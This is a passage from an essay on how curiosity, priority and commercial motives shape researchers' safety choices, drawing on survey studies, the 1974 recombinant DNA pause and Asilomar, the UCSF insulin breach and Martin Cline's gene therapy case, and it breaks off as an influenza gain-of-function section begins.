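# Curiosity and commerce as researchers' motives, and their effect on safety choices

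## What moves researchers, and how motives could affect safety

Some research carries risks for people outside the laboratory. Virologists can make a virus more dangerous while studying how it spreads, drug companies can find side effects in trials of their own products, and frontier labs (the companies that train the most capable AI models) can build systems they do not know how to control. Researchers on such projects sometimes have to decide whether to pause, tell anyone about a hazard, or take part at all.

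Researchers' choices about safety may depend on why they do research. One long-standing view is that scientists who love a problem will pursue it wherever it leads, so their enthusiasm is the danger. A rival view is that the danger comes from salaries, shares and competition for customers, and that people who work for love of the subject will be more careful. Sociologists and economists have studied scientists' motives since the 1940s, but mostly to explain careers, discoveries and patents, and much less often decisions about safety.

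### Motives and market pressure

Three motives matter most here, and one person can easily have all of them:

- The curiosity motive is the wish to do research for the pleasure of solving the problem or understanding the thing.
- The priority motive is the wish to be first, because scientists give credit for a discovery mainly to whoever publishes it first.
- The commercial motive is a researcher's own interest in salary, shares, patents or the sale of a product.

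Researchers who want credit for being first have more to lose from a delay than researchers driven by curiosity. Someone who wants the credit may lose nearly all of it by stopping for a year, whereas a curious researcher will usually find the puzzle still there, and can at least read the answer if someone else has solved it. The two motives look much alike from outside, since both lead people to work late and talk about little else.

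Market pressure is pressure on an organisation from rivals, investors and customers, whatever its staff personally want. Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist whose work on neural networks (programs that learn skills by analysing data) underlies today's chatbots, described an example when he resigned from Google in 2023. He told Cade Metz of the New York Times that Google had been a "proper steward" of the technology until the year before, careful about what it released. By his account, Google hurried to release a chatbot after Microsoft added one to its Bing search engine and threatened Google's main business. Google could have changed in this way even if its researchers had not become greedier. A researcher can also have a commercial motive when her employer is not under market pressure. For example, a professor may own shares in a start-up while her university faces no such pressure over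 her experiments.

### Pausing, disclosing and declining

To pause is to stop work because of its risks, with the option of resuming. A moratorium is a pause that a whole field agrees to or that an authority imposes. Molecular biologists agreed to one in 1974 for some experiments that joined DNA from different organisms. To decline is to refuse a project, customer, collaboration or job because of its risks. Hinton did something close to this in the 1980s, when the Defense Department funded most American AI research. By Metz's account, he left Carnegie Mellon University for Canada because he was reluctant to take Pentagon money, and he remains deeply opposed to what he calls "robot soldiers".

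Disclosure means telling overseers, colleagues or the public about a hazard or an unfavourable result. It is the hardest of the choices to score, because keeping quiet can also serve safety. Dual-use research is done for good ends, but someone could also use its results to do harm. In *The dual-use problem, scientific isolationism and the division of moral labour* (2014), the philosopher Thomas Douglas writes that a person faces a dual-use problem when a project is likely to create or spread scientific knowledge, when people could put that knowledge to both good and bad uses, and when the risk of misuse is serious enough to make it unclear whether the person may go ahead. An experiment may hurt no one, but the paper about it may still do harm, for instance by helping someone recreate the 1918 influenza virus. The same paper might also help vaccine makers prepare, or let another group find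 a mistake in it.

A researcher can disclose a hazard while withholding details that would help someone cause harm. For example, a laboratory can report an accident to its regulator and leave the instructions for making a virus out of its paper, and both acts reduce risk. A company that keeps all its results secret to protect a product may also withhold such instructions, but it conceals accidents too. The number of published papers is therefore a poor measure of either responsible or irresponsible conduct.

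### Merton's norms and the priority rule

In *The Normative Structure of Science* (1942), the American sociologist Robert K. Merton gave the classic account of what scientists expect of one another, naming four norms. Under universalism, scientists judge a claim by impersonal criteria, regardless of the race, nationality or standing of whoever makes it. Under "communism" (Merton's quotation marks), findings belong to the whole community, and scientists should not keep them secret. Disinterestedness means not bending results to one's own advantage. Under organised scepticism, scientists suspend judgement until they have examined the evidence and logic.

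Scientists race to be first because discoveries are common property, and a discoverer can own only the recognition for making one. Merton therefore treated quarrels over priority, such as the one between the supporters of Newton and of Leibniz over the calculus, as a normal result of the system. Later writers call the convention of crediting whoever is first the priority rule. It encourages scientists to publish, since nobody gets credit for a result that nobody has seen, and it penalises anyone who waits. Economists have since measured the resulting haste among biologists who work out protein structures.

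The norm of openness, as Merton stated it, had no exception for dangerous knowledge. His example of a violator was Henry Cavendish, the eighteenth-century chemist and physicist who left important discoveries unpublished. Merton observed that scientists condemn such suppression even when the person has no ulterior motive. They would likewise disapprove of a biologist who left a hazardous method out of a paper. In a later footnote, Merton remarked that the explosion at Hiroshima had made many more scientists aware of the social consequences of their work, but he left the four norms unchanged.

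Merton also thought that the search for special motives in scientists, such as a passion for knowledge, idle curiosity or concern for humanity, "appears to have been misdirected". In his view scientists have the usual wide range of motives, but their institutions exercise unusual control over them. He attributed the "virtual absence of fraud" in science to checking by expert colleagues, and found no good evidence that scientists were more upright than other people. Few observers would now call fraud virtually absent, but the mechanism is plausible. It makes conduct hard to predict from motives alone, because a vain scientist and a curious one may act alike if the same people are checking them.

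Peer scrutiny of the kind Merton described could keep scientists honest about their findings but do very little about the risks they take to get them. Colleagues who repeat an experiment learn whether the result is true, but not whether the first laboratory had adequate containment or whether anybody should have run the experiment.

### Evidence on pay, freedom and patents

Economists have tried to measure how much scientists value things other than money by looking at how much pay they will give up. Comparing different scientists hides this trade-off, because abler people tend to get offers that are better in every respect. Stern (2004) avoided this problem in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* by comparing the several job offers that postdoctoral biologists often receive before accepting one. Among offers to the same person, whose ability is constant, jobs with more room for science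 paid less. In a 1999 working paper, Stern estimated that firms that let their employees publish paid 25% less on average. The abstract of the 2004 paper reports the negative relationship without a figure. The pattern held when Stern excluded offers from universities.

A biologist who accepts a salary a quarter lower for permission to publish evidently wants something besides money, but it is less clear that the motive is curiosity. Publishing also lets a scientist claim priority and build the record needed for a later university post, so the biologist is probably motivated by a mix of love of science, desire for credit, and some longer-term thinking about income.

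Surveys give more direct evidence of motives. Sauermann and Stephan (2011), in *A multidimensional view of industrial and academic science*, used 2003 data from the US National Science Foundation on 5,018 life and physical scientists with doctorates who were doing research in companies or universities. Pay was "very important" to 47% of those in industry and 37% of those in academia. Independence was "very important" to 61% and 81%, respectively. These differences run in the expected direction, but the groups overlap heavily. If one scientist is picked at random from each sector, the chance is about 30% that only the industrial scientist rates pay "very important", about 20% that only the academic does, and about 50% that both do or neither does. Because academics made up 64% of the sample, more of the scientists who called pay "very important" worked in universities than in companies.

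The true gap may be smaller still. Sauermann and Stephan point out that academics may feel they ought to care about independence, while industrial scientists may feel freer to admit an interest in money. Independence is also an imperfect measure of curiosity, since a person can want it in order to pursue a prize or start a company. Their 2013 article from this work, *Conflicting Logics?*, concludes that accounts of industry and academia as opposed worlds tend to overstate the differences between them and ignore the variety within each.

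Patents are a weak sign of a commercial motive among academics, even though they look like the clearest one. In the working paper *Not in the job description* (published in a journal in 2020), Cohen, Sauermann and Stephan (2018) compared the motives 2,094 American academics reported in 2001 with the patent applications they listed in 2003 for the preceding five years. Among life scientists, those who scored one standard deviation higher on the wish to contribute to society had an expected patent count 59.8% higher. Among engineers, patenting went with the motives of intellectual challenge (68.3% higher) and career advancement (35.6% higher). Physical scientists who cared more about advancement had an expected count 33.0% lower, perhaps because commercial work in physics or chemistry takes time away from the research that earns promotion, while in engineering the two are often the same work.

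The importance people gave to salary was not significantly related to their number of patents in any of the three fields, although the abstract lists money among the motives correlated with patenting. These figures are correlations, some of the patent applications came before people were asked about their motives, and someone indifferent to salary may still want royalties. Still, on this evidence, an engineering professor's filing a patent is a better sign of a love of hard problems than of a love of money.

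### The case against curiosity

J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, gave the best-known evidence for the view that curiosity makes people reckless. At the 1954 hearing on his security clearance, he said that when you see something "technically sweet, you go ahead and do it", and that you argue about what to do with it only after the technical success. In 1949, when the available design for a hydrogen bomb looked poor, he had chaired a committee that advised against a crash effort to build one. But he told the hearing that the 1951 programme was "technically so sweet that you could not argue about that". By his account, a better design did much to end the argument, although the weapon was no less destructive.

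Hinton echoed Oppenheimer in a conversation at the Royal Society in London, described in The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015). He said that political systems would use AI "to terrorize people", and the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked why he was then doing the research. Hinton replied that he could give the usual arguments, "but the truth is that the prospect of discovery is too sweet". In 2023 he told Metz that he used to paraphrase Oppenheimer when people asked how he could work on something potentially dangerous. He no longer gives that answer.

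In its strongest form, the argument that curiosity makes research less safe has three parts. First, an employer or a government can steer people who work for money towards safer projects by moving the money, but people who would do the work for nothing are much harder to redirect. Second, curiosity draws people towards new and badly understood subjects, whose hazards nobody yet knows. Third, it comes with a respectable doctrine that excuses them from looking for those hazards. Douglas calls this doctrine scientific isolationism, the view that scientists may decide what to study without morally appraising its likely uses. He finds it in Marie Curie's statement that scientific work must be done for itself, "for the beauty of science", and in the Nobel laureate Roger Guillemin's claim that the use and misuse of knowledge are matters for politicians, engineers and technologists.

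Douglas himself rejects the strong form of isolationism. Most people think that a firm selling weapons, or household chemicals that can also go into illegal drugs, should consider what its customers are likely to do with them, and he sees no obvious reason to treat knowledge differently. He thinks the most promising defence of isolationism is a division of moral labour, in which scientists find things out and others worry about the uses. But he argues that this supports only a very weak version, which is of little practical help with dual-use problems.

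The "technically sweet" remarks are somewhat doubtful evidence of motive. Oppenheimer was explaining his conduct years later to a panel that was judging it, and Douglas reads his sentence as an attempt to justify himself, phrased as a description. Hinton worked for Google when he spoke to Bostrom, and Google had paid $44 million for the company he had founded with two students. He may well have been right that discovery moved him, but nobody else can tell from his circumstances, because the same work satisfied his curiosity, won him credit and paid him.

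### The case against money

The opposing argument is that delay matters more to a business than to a curious researcher. A puzzle is about as interesting next year as it is now, but a product that reaches the market a year late may lose most of its value, and the loss grows with the size of the market. Commercial interests can also discourage disclosure. A curious scientist would see an unexpected hazard as a finding, possibly the most interesting one of the year, while someone who owns shares in the product has a reason to sell them or to keep quiet. Employers can also decide what staff publish and dismiss those who object, so even a researcher with no interest in money has to consider the company's financial interests.

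Hinton's resignation illustrates the last point. He told Metz that he did not want to criticise Google or other companies publicly until he had left his job. He later objected to the suggestion that he had left in order to attack Google. Neowin's *Geoffrey Hinton, the "Godfather of AI", has departed Google* includes his correction that he left so that he could talk freely about the dangers of AI. Even by his account, working for a company had affected what one of the most eminent people in the field felt able to say about the risks of AI, without any reported threat or instruction.

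Commercial interests sometimes favour caution. A large company has a reputation and a profitable business to protect, which may be part of why Google held its chatbots back before 2023. According to Hinton, that restraint lasted until a competitor released one. The strongest argument that commercial motives harm safety is therefore about rivalry as much as greed. If that argument is right, even careful people in careful firms will speed up when a competitor does.

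### A worked illustration

A small piece of arithmetic helps to show where the two hypotheses disagree. It is an illustration only, and the numbers are invented. Suppose that a researcher pauses when

s × a × H > C + P + M

Here H is the harm at stake, s is the share of that harm the researcher counts when deciding, and a is the chance that pausing changes the outcome. On the right, C, P and M are the losses in curiosity, priority and income from delay. If H = 100, s = 0.2 and a = 0.5, the left side is 10.

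| Situation | Left side | Right side | Pause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curiosity and priority at stake (C = 1, P = 5) | 10 | 6 | Yes |
| Income at stake as well (M = 20) | 10 | 26 | No |
| No income at stake, but rivals cut a to 0.05 | 1 | 6 | No |

With these numbers, income prevents the pause. Since s × H is only 20, a researcher facing costs of 26 would carry on even if certain that stopping would avert the harm. When rivals are sure to continue, however, the priority cost of 5 is enough to prevent a pause even with no income at stake.

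Other numbers support the case against curiosity. A researcher with C = 12 would carry on even without caring about credit or income. Scientific isolationism amounts to setting s to zero, and then any loss from delay is enough to prevent a pause. The hypotheses differ in the sizes they assume for the terms, which nobody has measured directly.

The rule has no separate term for market pressure. Market pressure lowers a, since a rival will do what the researcher leaves undone, and raises M when an employer ties pay or jobs to a release date. It can also leave the researcher with no say in the decision. If everyone stops under a moratorium, a might rise to 0.9 and the priority cost fall to zero, making the comparison 18 for stopping against 1 for continuing. Someone who still stood to lose 20 in income would continue, at 21 against 18, unless the moratorium also stopped competitors from taking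 the customers.

The rule oversimplifies in at least two ways. It treats the costs as fixed and positive, although a scientist can earn credit by being the first to describe a hazard, and a company can lose more money from an accident than from a delay. It also treats the estimates on the left as independent of the wishes on the right. Hinton told Metz that he consoled himself with "the normal excuse", that somebody else would have done the work if he had not. This amounts to claiming that a was close to zero. The claim may have been true, but a person who wants to continue the work has a strong motive to believe it.

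A change in a researcher's conduct does not show a change in motive. Hinton said he had once thought machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer thought so. His estimate of the danger had risen, though his curiosity may not have changed since 2015.

The same reasoning applies to the other choices, with some changes. For someone deciding whether to decline a job, *a* depends largely on how easily the employer can hire someone equally able. For someone deciding whether to disclose, the main drawbacks may be an employer's anger and a lost sale, and delay may hardly matter.

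### Why sector is an imperfect measure of motive

Few studies record both researchers' motives and their safety choices. Many comparisons therefore use sector (university, company or government) as a proxy for motive, treating academics as curious and industrial scientists as commercial. The overlap in the two groups' survey answers is a reason to distrust this approach. Even where the sectors differ, it is hard to say why.

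Scientists in industry and academia have different motives partly because people choose their employers. Sauermann and Stephan looked separately at scientists who had graduated within the previous three years and had had little time to absorb the habits of a workplace. Among these recent graduates, 54% of those in industry called salary "very important", against 38% in academia. For independence, the figures were 60% and 74%. Employers may also shape the people they hire. Academics further from graduation valued independence more, which fits the idea that universities teach people to want it. But industrial scientists further from graduation valued money less, the opposite of what we would expect if companies taught people to want money. A single survey cannot separate the effects of age from differences between generations, so neither trend is strong evidence either way.

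Academic and industrial scientists also do different kinds of work. About two thirds of the academics did mainly basic research, while more than 90% of the industrial scientists did applied research or development. Development work yields fewer papers in either sector, which affects any comparison of openness. In the raw figures, 92% of academics and 62% of industrial scientists had published at least once in five years. After Sauermann and Stephan adjusted for the kind of work and other characteristics, the predicted figures were 92% and 71%. Part of what looks like corporate secrecy was therefore a difference in tasks. A comparison of accident reports or safety training would have the same problem if one sector handled more dangerous materials than the other.

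Half of the industrial scientists had applied for a patent in the previous five years, compared with 16% of the academics, and the gap barely narrowed after similar adjustments (46% against 14%). But in the same analysis, how much scientists valued money and independence was unrelated to whether they patented. Sauermann and Stephan suggest that managers may make most patenting decisions, or that scientists patent for reasons other than money. If university and company laboratories differ in how often they pause or disclose, the difference could likewise come from employers' rules and the pressure on employers, even if researchers in both places want much the same things.

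## Recombinant DNA: an academic pause and the arrival of companies, 1974 to 1982

In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut DNA at chosen points with enzymes and to join pieces from different species. They usually put the foreign piece into a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria copy along with their own. They then put the plasmid into *Escherichia coli* (E. coli), a common gut bacterium, which copied the foreign gene as it multiplied. Biologists call the joined molecules recombinant DNA and copying a gene in this way cloning. If the bacteria used the gene to make its protein, a tank of them could produce a human hormone. The historian Yi (2025), in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, traces this idea to a PhD proposal that Peter Lobban, a Stanford student, wrote in 1969. People in the field therefore saw a use for the technique before anyone had made it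 work.

The main fear was that a strain of E. coli carrying a gene from a cancer virus, or a new resistance to antibiotics, might escape in a laboratory worker's gut and spread. E. coli lives in the human intestine and exchanges genes with other bacteria, some of which cause disease.

One laboratory gave up an experiment over safety concerns three years before the whole field paused. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, had suggested that his student Janet Mertz put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that can cause tumours, into E. coli. When Mertz described the plan at a summer course in 1971, one of the instructors, Robert Pollack, telephoned Berg to talk him out of it, and Berg and Mertz dropped the experiment. In 1973 another of Berg's students, John Morrow, cloned animal DNA in bacteria with Stanley Cohen of Stanford and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF).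 Yi describes this as an experiment that Mertz could not do because of the worry about hazards. Cohen and Boyer later obtained the patents on the method. Mertz left for England after her doctorate to work on other tools, partly because the social and ethical implications of genetic engineering troubled her. Berg won a Nobel Prize in 1980, so Mertz seems to have lost more through the caution than he did.

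### The 1974 letter

Biologists at a conference in the summer of 1973 heard about the new experiments and asked the US National Academy of Sciences to look into them. The Academy turned to Berg, who formed a committee. In July 1974 its members published a letter in the journal *Science*. Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists throughout the world to defer two types of experiment voluntarily:

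- making plasmids that would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics, or the ability to make toxins, that they did not already have; and
- joining DNA from cancer-causing or other animal viruses to plasmids or to other DNA that copies itself.

They also asked scientists to think carefully before cloning animal DNA in general, but did not ask them to stop. They wanted the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, to set up an advisory committee, and they called for an international meeting early the next year. They admitted that they were judging potential risk without evidence of actual harm, and that some worthwhile experiments would be delayed or might never happen. Boyer and Cohen, two of the people best placed to do the deferred work, both signed.

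The voluntary pause lasted seven months. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* says it was "universally observed". In *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, a paper for the US National Bioethics Advisory Commission, the physician and policy scholar Cook-Deegan writes only that nobody knows of a violation. This more careful wording is better, since nobody was inspecting laboratories. Secret violations were probably still rare, because a scientist who wanted credit for a forbidden experiment would have had to publish it.

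The seven-month delay did little harm to most laboratories, and since rivals had stopped too, few people were beaten to a result because of it. But Yi points out that the pause did make it harder to settle who had invented what. For Berg, the main burdens were lost time and frustration. During the later debate in Congress, he wrote to a senator that the exercise had become "nightmarish and disastrous" for him and many colleagues, in a letter quoted by Distillations, the Science History Institute's magazine.

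Many scientists protested the request to stop. Charles Thomas of Harvard Medical School, who sat on the NIH committee that wrote the later rules, called the dangers imaginary. Other critics thought Berg's committee had framed the problem too narrowly. Ethan Signer, an MIT biologist who had taught Mertz, warned on television that the technique could lead to the genetic engineering of people, a possibility the letter did not mention.

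### Asilomar and the NIH guidelines

About 150 people, mostly molecular biologists with a few lawyers, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975. The 16 journalists there agreed to file nothing until the meeting ended. Alexander Capron, a lawyer who attended, recalled that concern about dangers had prompted the meeting but that most of those attending were "worked up about how exciting it will be" (Michigan Public, 2025). He was speaking fifty years later, but his account fits the participants' decision to resume most experiments, with safeguards matched to the risk. They agreed to postpone a few of the most dangerous experiments and singled out large-scale work as needing care. In the *Summary statement of the Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA molecules* (1975), Berg and his fellow organisers noted that the technique had no practical application yet, though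 they expected it to have important ones.

On the day the conference ended, the new NIH advisory committee adopted the draft statement as interim rules for government-funded research. The full NIH guidelines, issued in June 1976, matched each kind of experiment with a level of physical containment (the design and working practices of the laboratory) and of biological containment (weakened bacteria, and plasmids unlikely to spread). They applied to NIH-supported research (NIH, *Recombinant DNA Research Guidelines Draft Environmental Impact Statement*, 1976), and other federal agencies soon adopted them. A company spending its own money did not have to follow them. Members of Congress introduced bills to extend the rules to industry, but none became law.

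The NIH loosened the rules as no evidence of harm emerged. In January 1980, it lowered the physical containment required for some experiments with a laboratory strain of E. coli used in about 80% of all studies (Congressional Research Service, 1982). The rules were therefore tightest in the two or three years after 1976, when companies were entering the field.

### A patent application during the pause

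Stanford applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's basic technique in November 1974, during the pause and three months before Asilomar. American law gave inventors a year after publication to apply, and their paper had appeared in November 1973, so the deadline probably explains the timing better than any plan to exploit the conference. Yi reports that Berg and Morrow both knew about Stanford's patent efforts before the conference.

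Most participants did not know about the patent. The South Seattle Emerald's *Scientists Came Together to Set Biosafety Standards at Asilomar* (2025) describes an organiser from Stanford, evidently Berg, who kept quiet because he feared the news would wreck the meeting. People would have suspected the scientists of wanting protocols of any kind, just to end the moratorium and start making money. The organiser had no share in the invention, and if the newspaper's retelling of his reasons is right, he withheld the news to protect a meeting about safety.

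Boyer founded Genentech in 1976 with Robert Swanson, an investor. That year Stanford asked the NIH to review its policy on patenting recombinant DNA inventions, which led to the NIH's *The Patenting of Recombinant DNA Research Inventions Developed Under DHEW Support* (1977). Stanford argued that a patent would help safety because its owner could control how others used the technique. Yi finds little evidence that patenting had this effect, and points to the race that followed.

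### The UCSF insulin episode

Insulin was an obvious first product. People with diabetes were injecting animal insulin, which often caused allergic reactions, and bacteria might make human insulin. Several groups were trying to clone an insulin gene, including William Rutter and Howard Goodman's at UCSF and Walter Gilbert's at Harvard. Cook-Deegan describes laboratories working around the clock as they neared a result, while the NIH committee that approved their materials met four times a year.

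The UCSF group started with the rat gene and wanted to carry it in pBR322, a plasmid that Boyer's laboratory had built. The plasmid was easier to use than the alternatives, and its designers thought it less likely to spread between bacteria. Under the guidelines, the committee could approve a plasmid, but nobody could use it until the NIH director had certified it. The following sequence of events comes from Cook-Deegan's account and the 1995 court judgment that he reprints.

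| 1977 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 15–17 January | The NIH committee provisionally approves pBR322. Colleagues pass on the news by telephone, and Axel Ullrich, a postdoctoral researcher at UCSF, starts using it. |
| 4 February | Ullrich and others learn at a laboratory meeting that the director has not certified the plasmid. |
| 1–2 March | An NIH official tells Goodman the same thing. Ullrich confirms that he has cloned the gene. |
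| 9–15 March | Goodman talks to Eli Lilly, a drug company that sold insulin, and to Genentech. |
| 19 March | Ullrich destroys the bacteria, after Rutter has spoken to the NIH's deputy director. |
| 18 April | The NIH certifies another plasmid, pMB9, and Ullrich clones the gene again. |
| 23–27 May | Rutter and Goodman announce the result without mentioning the breach, and the university applies for a patent. |
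| 7 July | The NIH certifies pBR322. |
| 30 September | *Science* reports the breach. |

Confusion explains the first three weeks well. Ullrich had been in the United States for only six months and said he had not known that approval and certification were different. Peter Seeburg, another postdoctoral researcher at UCSF, made the same mistake with the gene for rat growth hormone. Rutter, a head of department, agreed to Ullrich's plan without checking. Competition was partly responsible for the confusion, since laboratories were in such a hurry that they relied on telephone calls.

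After 4 February the researchers knew the rule. They made no new clones with pBR322, but they grew and examined the ones they had until at least 3 March. The university's biosafety committee later found no satisfactory explanation for this. The most likely explanation is that they wanted to be the first to clone a mammalian gene. Ullrich was close to doing it, other groups were trying to do the same, and stopping would have meant starting again with a worse plasmid.

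The earliest evidence of financial incentives is from 9 March, a week after Ullrich had confirmed his result, when Goodman's notes record that Genentech offered Goodman research money, shares and consulting work. On 15 March he noted a conversation with the company about the "Boyer plasmid": "Lay low. Not approved. Can't apply for patent yet." The inventors were also entitled to half of the university's net profits from any patent. Rutter told a Senate subcommittee that November that commercial interests had played no part. But in 1995 a federal judge, ruling in the university's patent suit against Eli Lilly, concluded that the researchers had kept purified DNA from the forbidden clones, continued to use it, and published the resulting data as if they came from pMB9. The judge found that commercial interests closely tied to Genentech had driven this continued use.

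The university disputed much of this. Gilbert, the expert witness the judge chiefly relied on, had been one of UCSF's rivals in the race, although one of the university's own experts agreed with him that a key match between the two sets of data was very unlikely to be chance. On appeal, the Federal Circuit overturned the ruling that misconduct had made the patent unenforceable (*The Regents of the University of California v. Eli Lilly and Company*, 1997). It held that a patent examiner would not have cared which plasmid the researchers had used, but this did not resolve the question of their motive.

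Money therefore explains what the researchers hid better than it explains what they did in the lab. They had broken the rule, and knew it, before the first recorded talks with a company. Ullrich's superiors may well have been thinking about profits before then, since Genentech had existed since the previous year and everyone knew that insulin would sell. But no document from those weeks shows this, and the race for credit would have been reason enough to break the rule.

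They also had a political reason to stay silent. Congress was considering strict laws that spring, and Cook-Deegan thinks news of the breach might have helped to pass one. According to Rutter, the NIH's deputy director, DeWitt Stetten, agreed with him that no formal disclosure was necessary.

The breach probably endangered nobody. Tests completed in May 1977 showed that pBR322, in weakened bacteria, was among the safest combinations available, and the certified plasmid that replaced it was less safe. The episode is much better evidence about whether researchers obeyed rules and disclosed breaches than about whether they took risks with other people's health.

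### Companies and rules that did not bind them

Genentech won the race for human insulin in 1978, using a gene that its collaborators had built chemically. Because the gene did not come from human tissue, they avoided the strictest containment rules, which slowed Genentech's academic competitors. Nobody could have made the company follow the guidelines, but it still gained from choosing a method that suited them.

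Cook-Deegan writes that researchers using private money followed the guidelines voluntarily. The limit on culture volume gave companies the strongest reason not to. Without special permission, researchers were not supposed to grow more than 10 litres of recombinant bacteria at a time, which was plenty for an experiment but too little for making a drug. Companies including Eli Lilly and Genentech applied to the NIH for permission to grow more. In 1980 the NIH added a formal scheme that let companies submit projects for review while keeping their trade secrets.

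Critics argued that industrial self-policing had never worked, and they wanted the rules to be compulsory. They asked that anyone exceeding 10 litres first show that the organism was harmless, test the waste for surviving organisms and monitor workers' health.

The lack of known corporate violations is weak evidence of good behaviour, because outsiders had much less chance of finding one. A reporter exposed the breach at UCSF. The Environmental Defense Fund, a campaign group, learned through a freedom-of-information request that Thomas's paperwork at Harvard was incomplete, though investigators later cleared him of breaking the guidelines. Neither campaigners nor the NIH had comparable access to private companies, and details of Genentech's talks with Goodman came out only because of a lawsuit years later.

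Companies had good reasons to comply. They expected Congress to act if they embarrassed themselves, they needed regulators to approve their drugs, and some towns had passed their own rules. Asking for permission was also little burden as long as the NIH usually gave it. The evidence suggests that firms accepted oversight that let them proceed, but we cannot tell from it whether they would have obeyed a refusal.

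### Martin Cline's gene therapy attempt

Martin Cline, who headed haematology and oncology at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), committed the most serious known violation of the period, and no company was involved. In July 1980 he treated two young women with thalassaemia, an inherited blood disease, one in Israel and one in Italy. He took cells from each woman, mixed them with recombinant DNA, and put them back after using radiation to make room in her bone marrow.

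UCLA's ethics committee had been considering a similar proposal from Cline for 14 months. He had resisted outside review because he wanted to keep his ideas from competitors. All four experts who eventually advised the committee thought the experiment premature, and the committee rejected the proposal just after he had treated the second patient. Cline had told the Israeli hospital and both patients that he would not use recombinant DNA. When an NIH ethicist phoned him about the rumours, he denied having attempted gene therapy.

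Cline said he had acted for his patients. Cook-Deegan doubts this, because Cline misled them and a better-tested treatment, which later helped both patients, was becoming available. He suspects Cline wanted to be first and to be famous. Curiosity is a poor explanation, because a curious scientist would have wanted to see the results of a laboratory test of whether the inserted gene would work, and Cline went ahead before his Italian collaborator had them.

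Cline's punishment was heavy. The Harvard Crimson's *UCLA to Investigate Geneticist* (1980) reported that UCLA had asked him to step down temporarily as division chief. He later resigned. The NIH ended several of his grants. The Departmental Appeals Board's *UCLA School of Medicine* (1982), a ruling that does not name him, puts the sum withheld under one grant at $162,283.

### Why the pause held

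One common explanation of Asilomar's success is that little money was at stake. In 1974 almost everyone able to do the experiments worked for a university or a public institute, as Berg later pointed out, and no investor was waiting for results. The order of events only partly supports this explanation. The pause held before Genentech was founded, and the UCSF breach came the year after, but the breach began before the researchers' first recorded talks with any company.

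But some money was already in the field. Cohen and Boyer, who both signed the 1974 letter, had an invention that Stanford was patenting that autumn, and Cobb (2025), in *Money and murder*, records that company representatives came to Asilomar. The pause survived because it did not interfere with these commercial interests. The patent covered experiments that Cohen and Boyer had finished in 1973, and they could wait seven months to profit from them. The explanation is more accurate if narrowed to say that nobody's income that winter depended on doing the experiments that the letter ruled out.

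The pause was also short, which probably mattered at least as much. Berg and his colleagues asked for a delay in two types of experiment and promised a meeting within months. Cook-Deegan compares this to holding position for "a few laps under the caution flag", and thinks that heavier or less flexible rules would have led to more breaches. Later moratoria, such as the one on certain influenza experiments, kept researchers waiting much longer.

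The field was also small enough for its leading members to meet in one hall, and news spread through gossip. The chairman of UCSF's biosafety committee first heard about pBR322 from rumours that began with a technician, and blood specialists were talking about Cline's experiment within weeks. Anyone who broke the pause would have had to face colleagues who knew, and several of the most eminent had signed the letter.

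Fear of legislation cannot explain the pause, because Congress began seriously considering bills only in 1977, two years after the pause had ended. It does help explain why scientists kept to the guidelines afterwards, when many had stopped believing in the hazard. Fear of losing grants also helps explain the later compliance but not the pause. In 1974 the NIH had no rule that a grantee could break. Once it had rules, it could act against grantees, and it suspended Thomas's recombinant DNA grants for five months during an investigation that cleared him. He thought the rules pointless, but nobody in his laboratory said he had ever disobeyed them.

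Comparing 1974 with 1977 cannot show how much money mattered, because by 1977 the restrictions had also lasted longer, scientists were less afraid and the prizes were closer. Gilbert's group at Harvard is a more useful comparison, since it was in the same race in the same year. According to The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Violations* (1977), the Harvard researchers were taking considerably longer over similar experiments, and scientists had begun to ask how UCSF had been so quick under such strict rules. Strong incentives evidently did not lead every laboratory to break the rules, although UCSF had more opportunity to do so because pBR322 came from a laboratory in the same university.

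On balance, a short request, a small community and fear of the hazard explain the pause of 1974 better than the absence of money does. Money had more effect on what people disclosed, even before Asilomar, when Berg kept quiet about the patent.

### The fiftieth anniversary

Scientists and historians met at Asilomar again in February 2025, and several used the anniversary to question the 1975 meeting's reputation. Hurlbut (2025), in *Taking responsibility*, argued that its real legacy was a model of scientists governing themselves, which protected their autonomy in the short run but eventually bred public distrust. The virologist Wain-Hobson, in *Spineless again*, highlighted the historian Susan Wright's point that its organisers had kept military, industrial and medical uses off the agenda. One of the original participants, quoted by Yi, had complained years earlier that the meeting did little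 or nothing about the effect of business on universities.

These critics judge Asilomar by a broader standard than whether scientists stopped when asked. The narrow agenda was a weakness by that standard, but it probably made agreement easier, because biologists could agree about which bacteria to use even if they could not have agreed about patents or weapons.

The anniversary meeting had a much wider agenda. Cobb's *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will* (Los Angeles Review of Books, 2025) describes five themes, covering subjects such as pathogen research and biological weapons, with participants moving between parallel sessions. No issue dominated, and Cobb thought a single, focused discussion like the one in 1975 could never have happened there.

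## Influenza gain-of-function research, 2011 to 2026

Gain-of-function research alters viruses, other infectious agents or toxins in ways that make them better at causing disease, spreading or infecting new hosts. Scientists do it to predict how viruses will evolve and to prepare vaccines, according to *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* (2026), published by CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota. Critics fear that an altered virus could escape from a laboratory, or that someone could use a published paper to recreate it.

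Public money paid for the best-known experiments, and nobody expected to sell an altered flu virus. If researchers' carelessness comes from commercial motives, the laboratories that did this work should have been unusually careful. There was some commercial interest, since one leading researcher, Yoshihiro Kawaoka, had co-founded a flu vaccine company. But no product launch depended on the experiments, and researchers who stopped stood to lose mainly time, credit and grants.

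### The 2011 experiments and the dispute over publishing them

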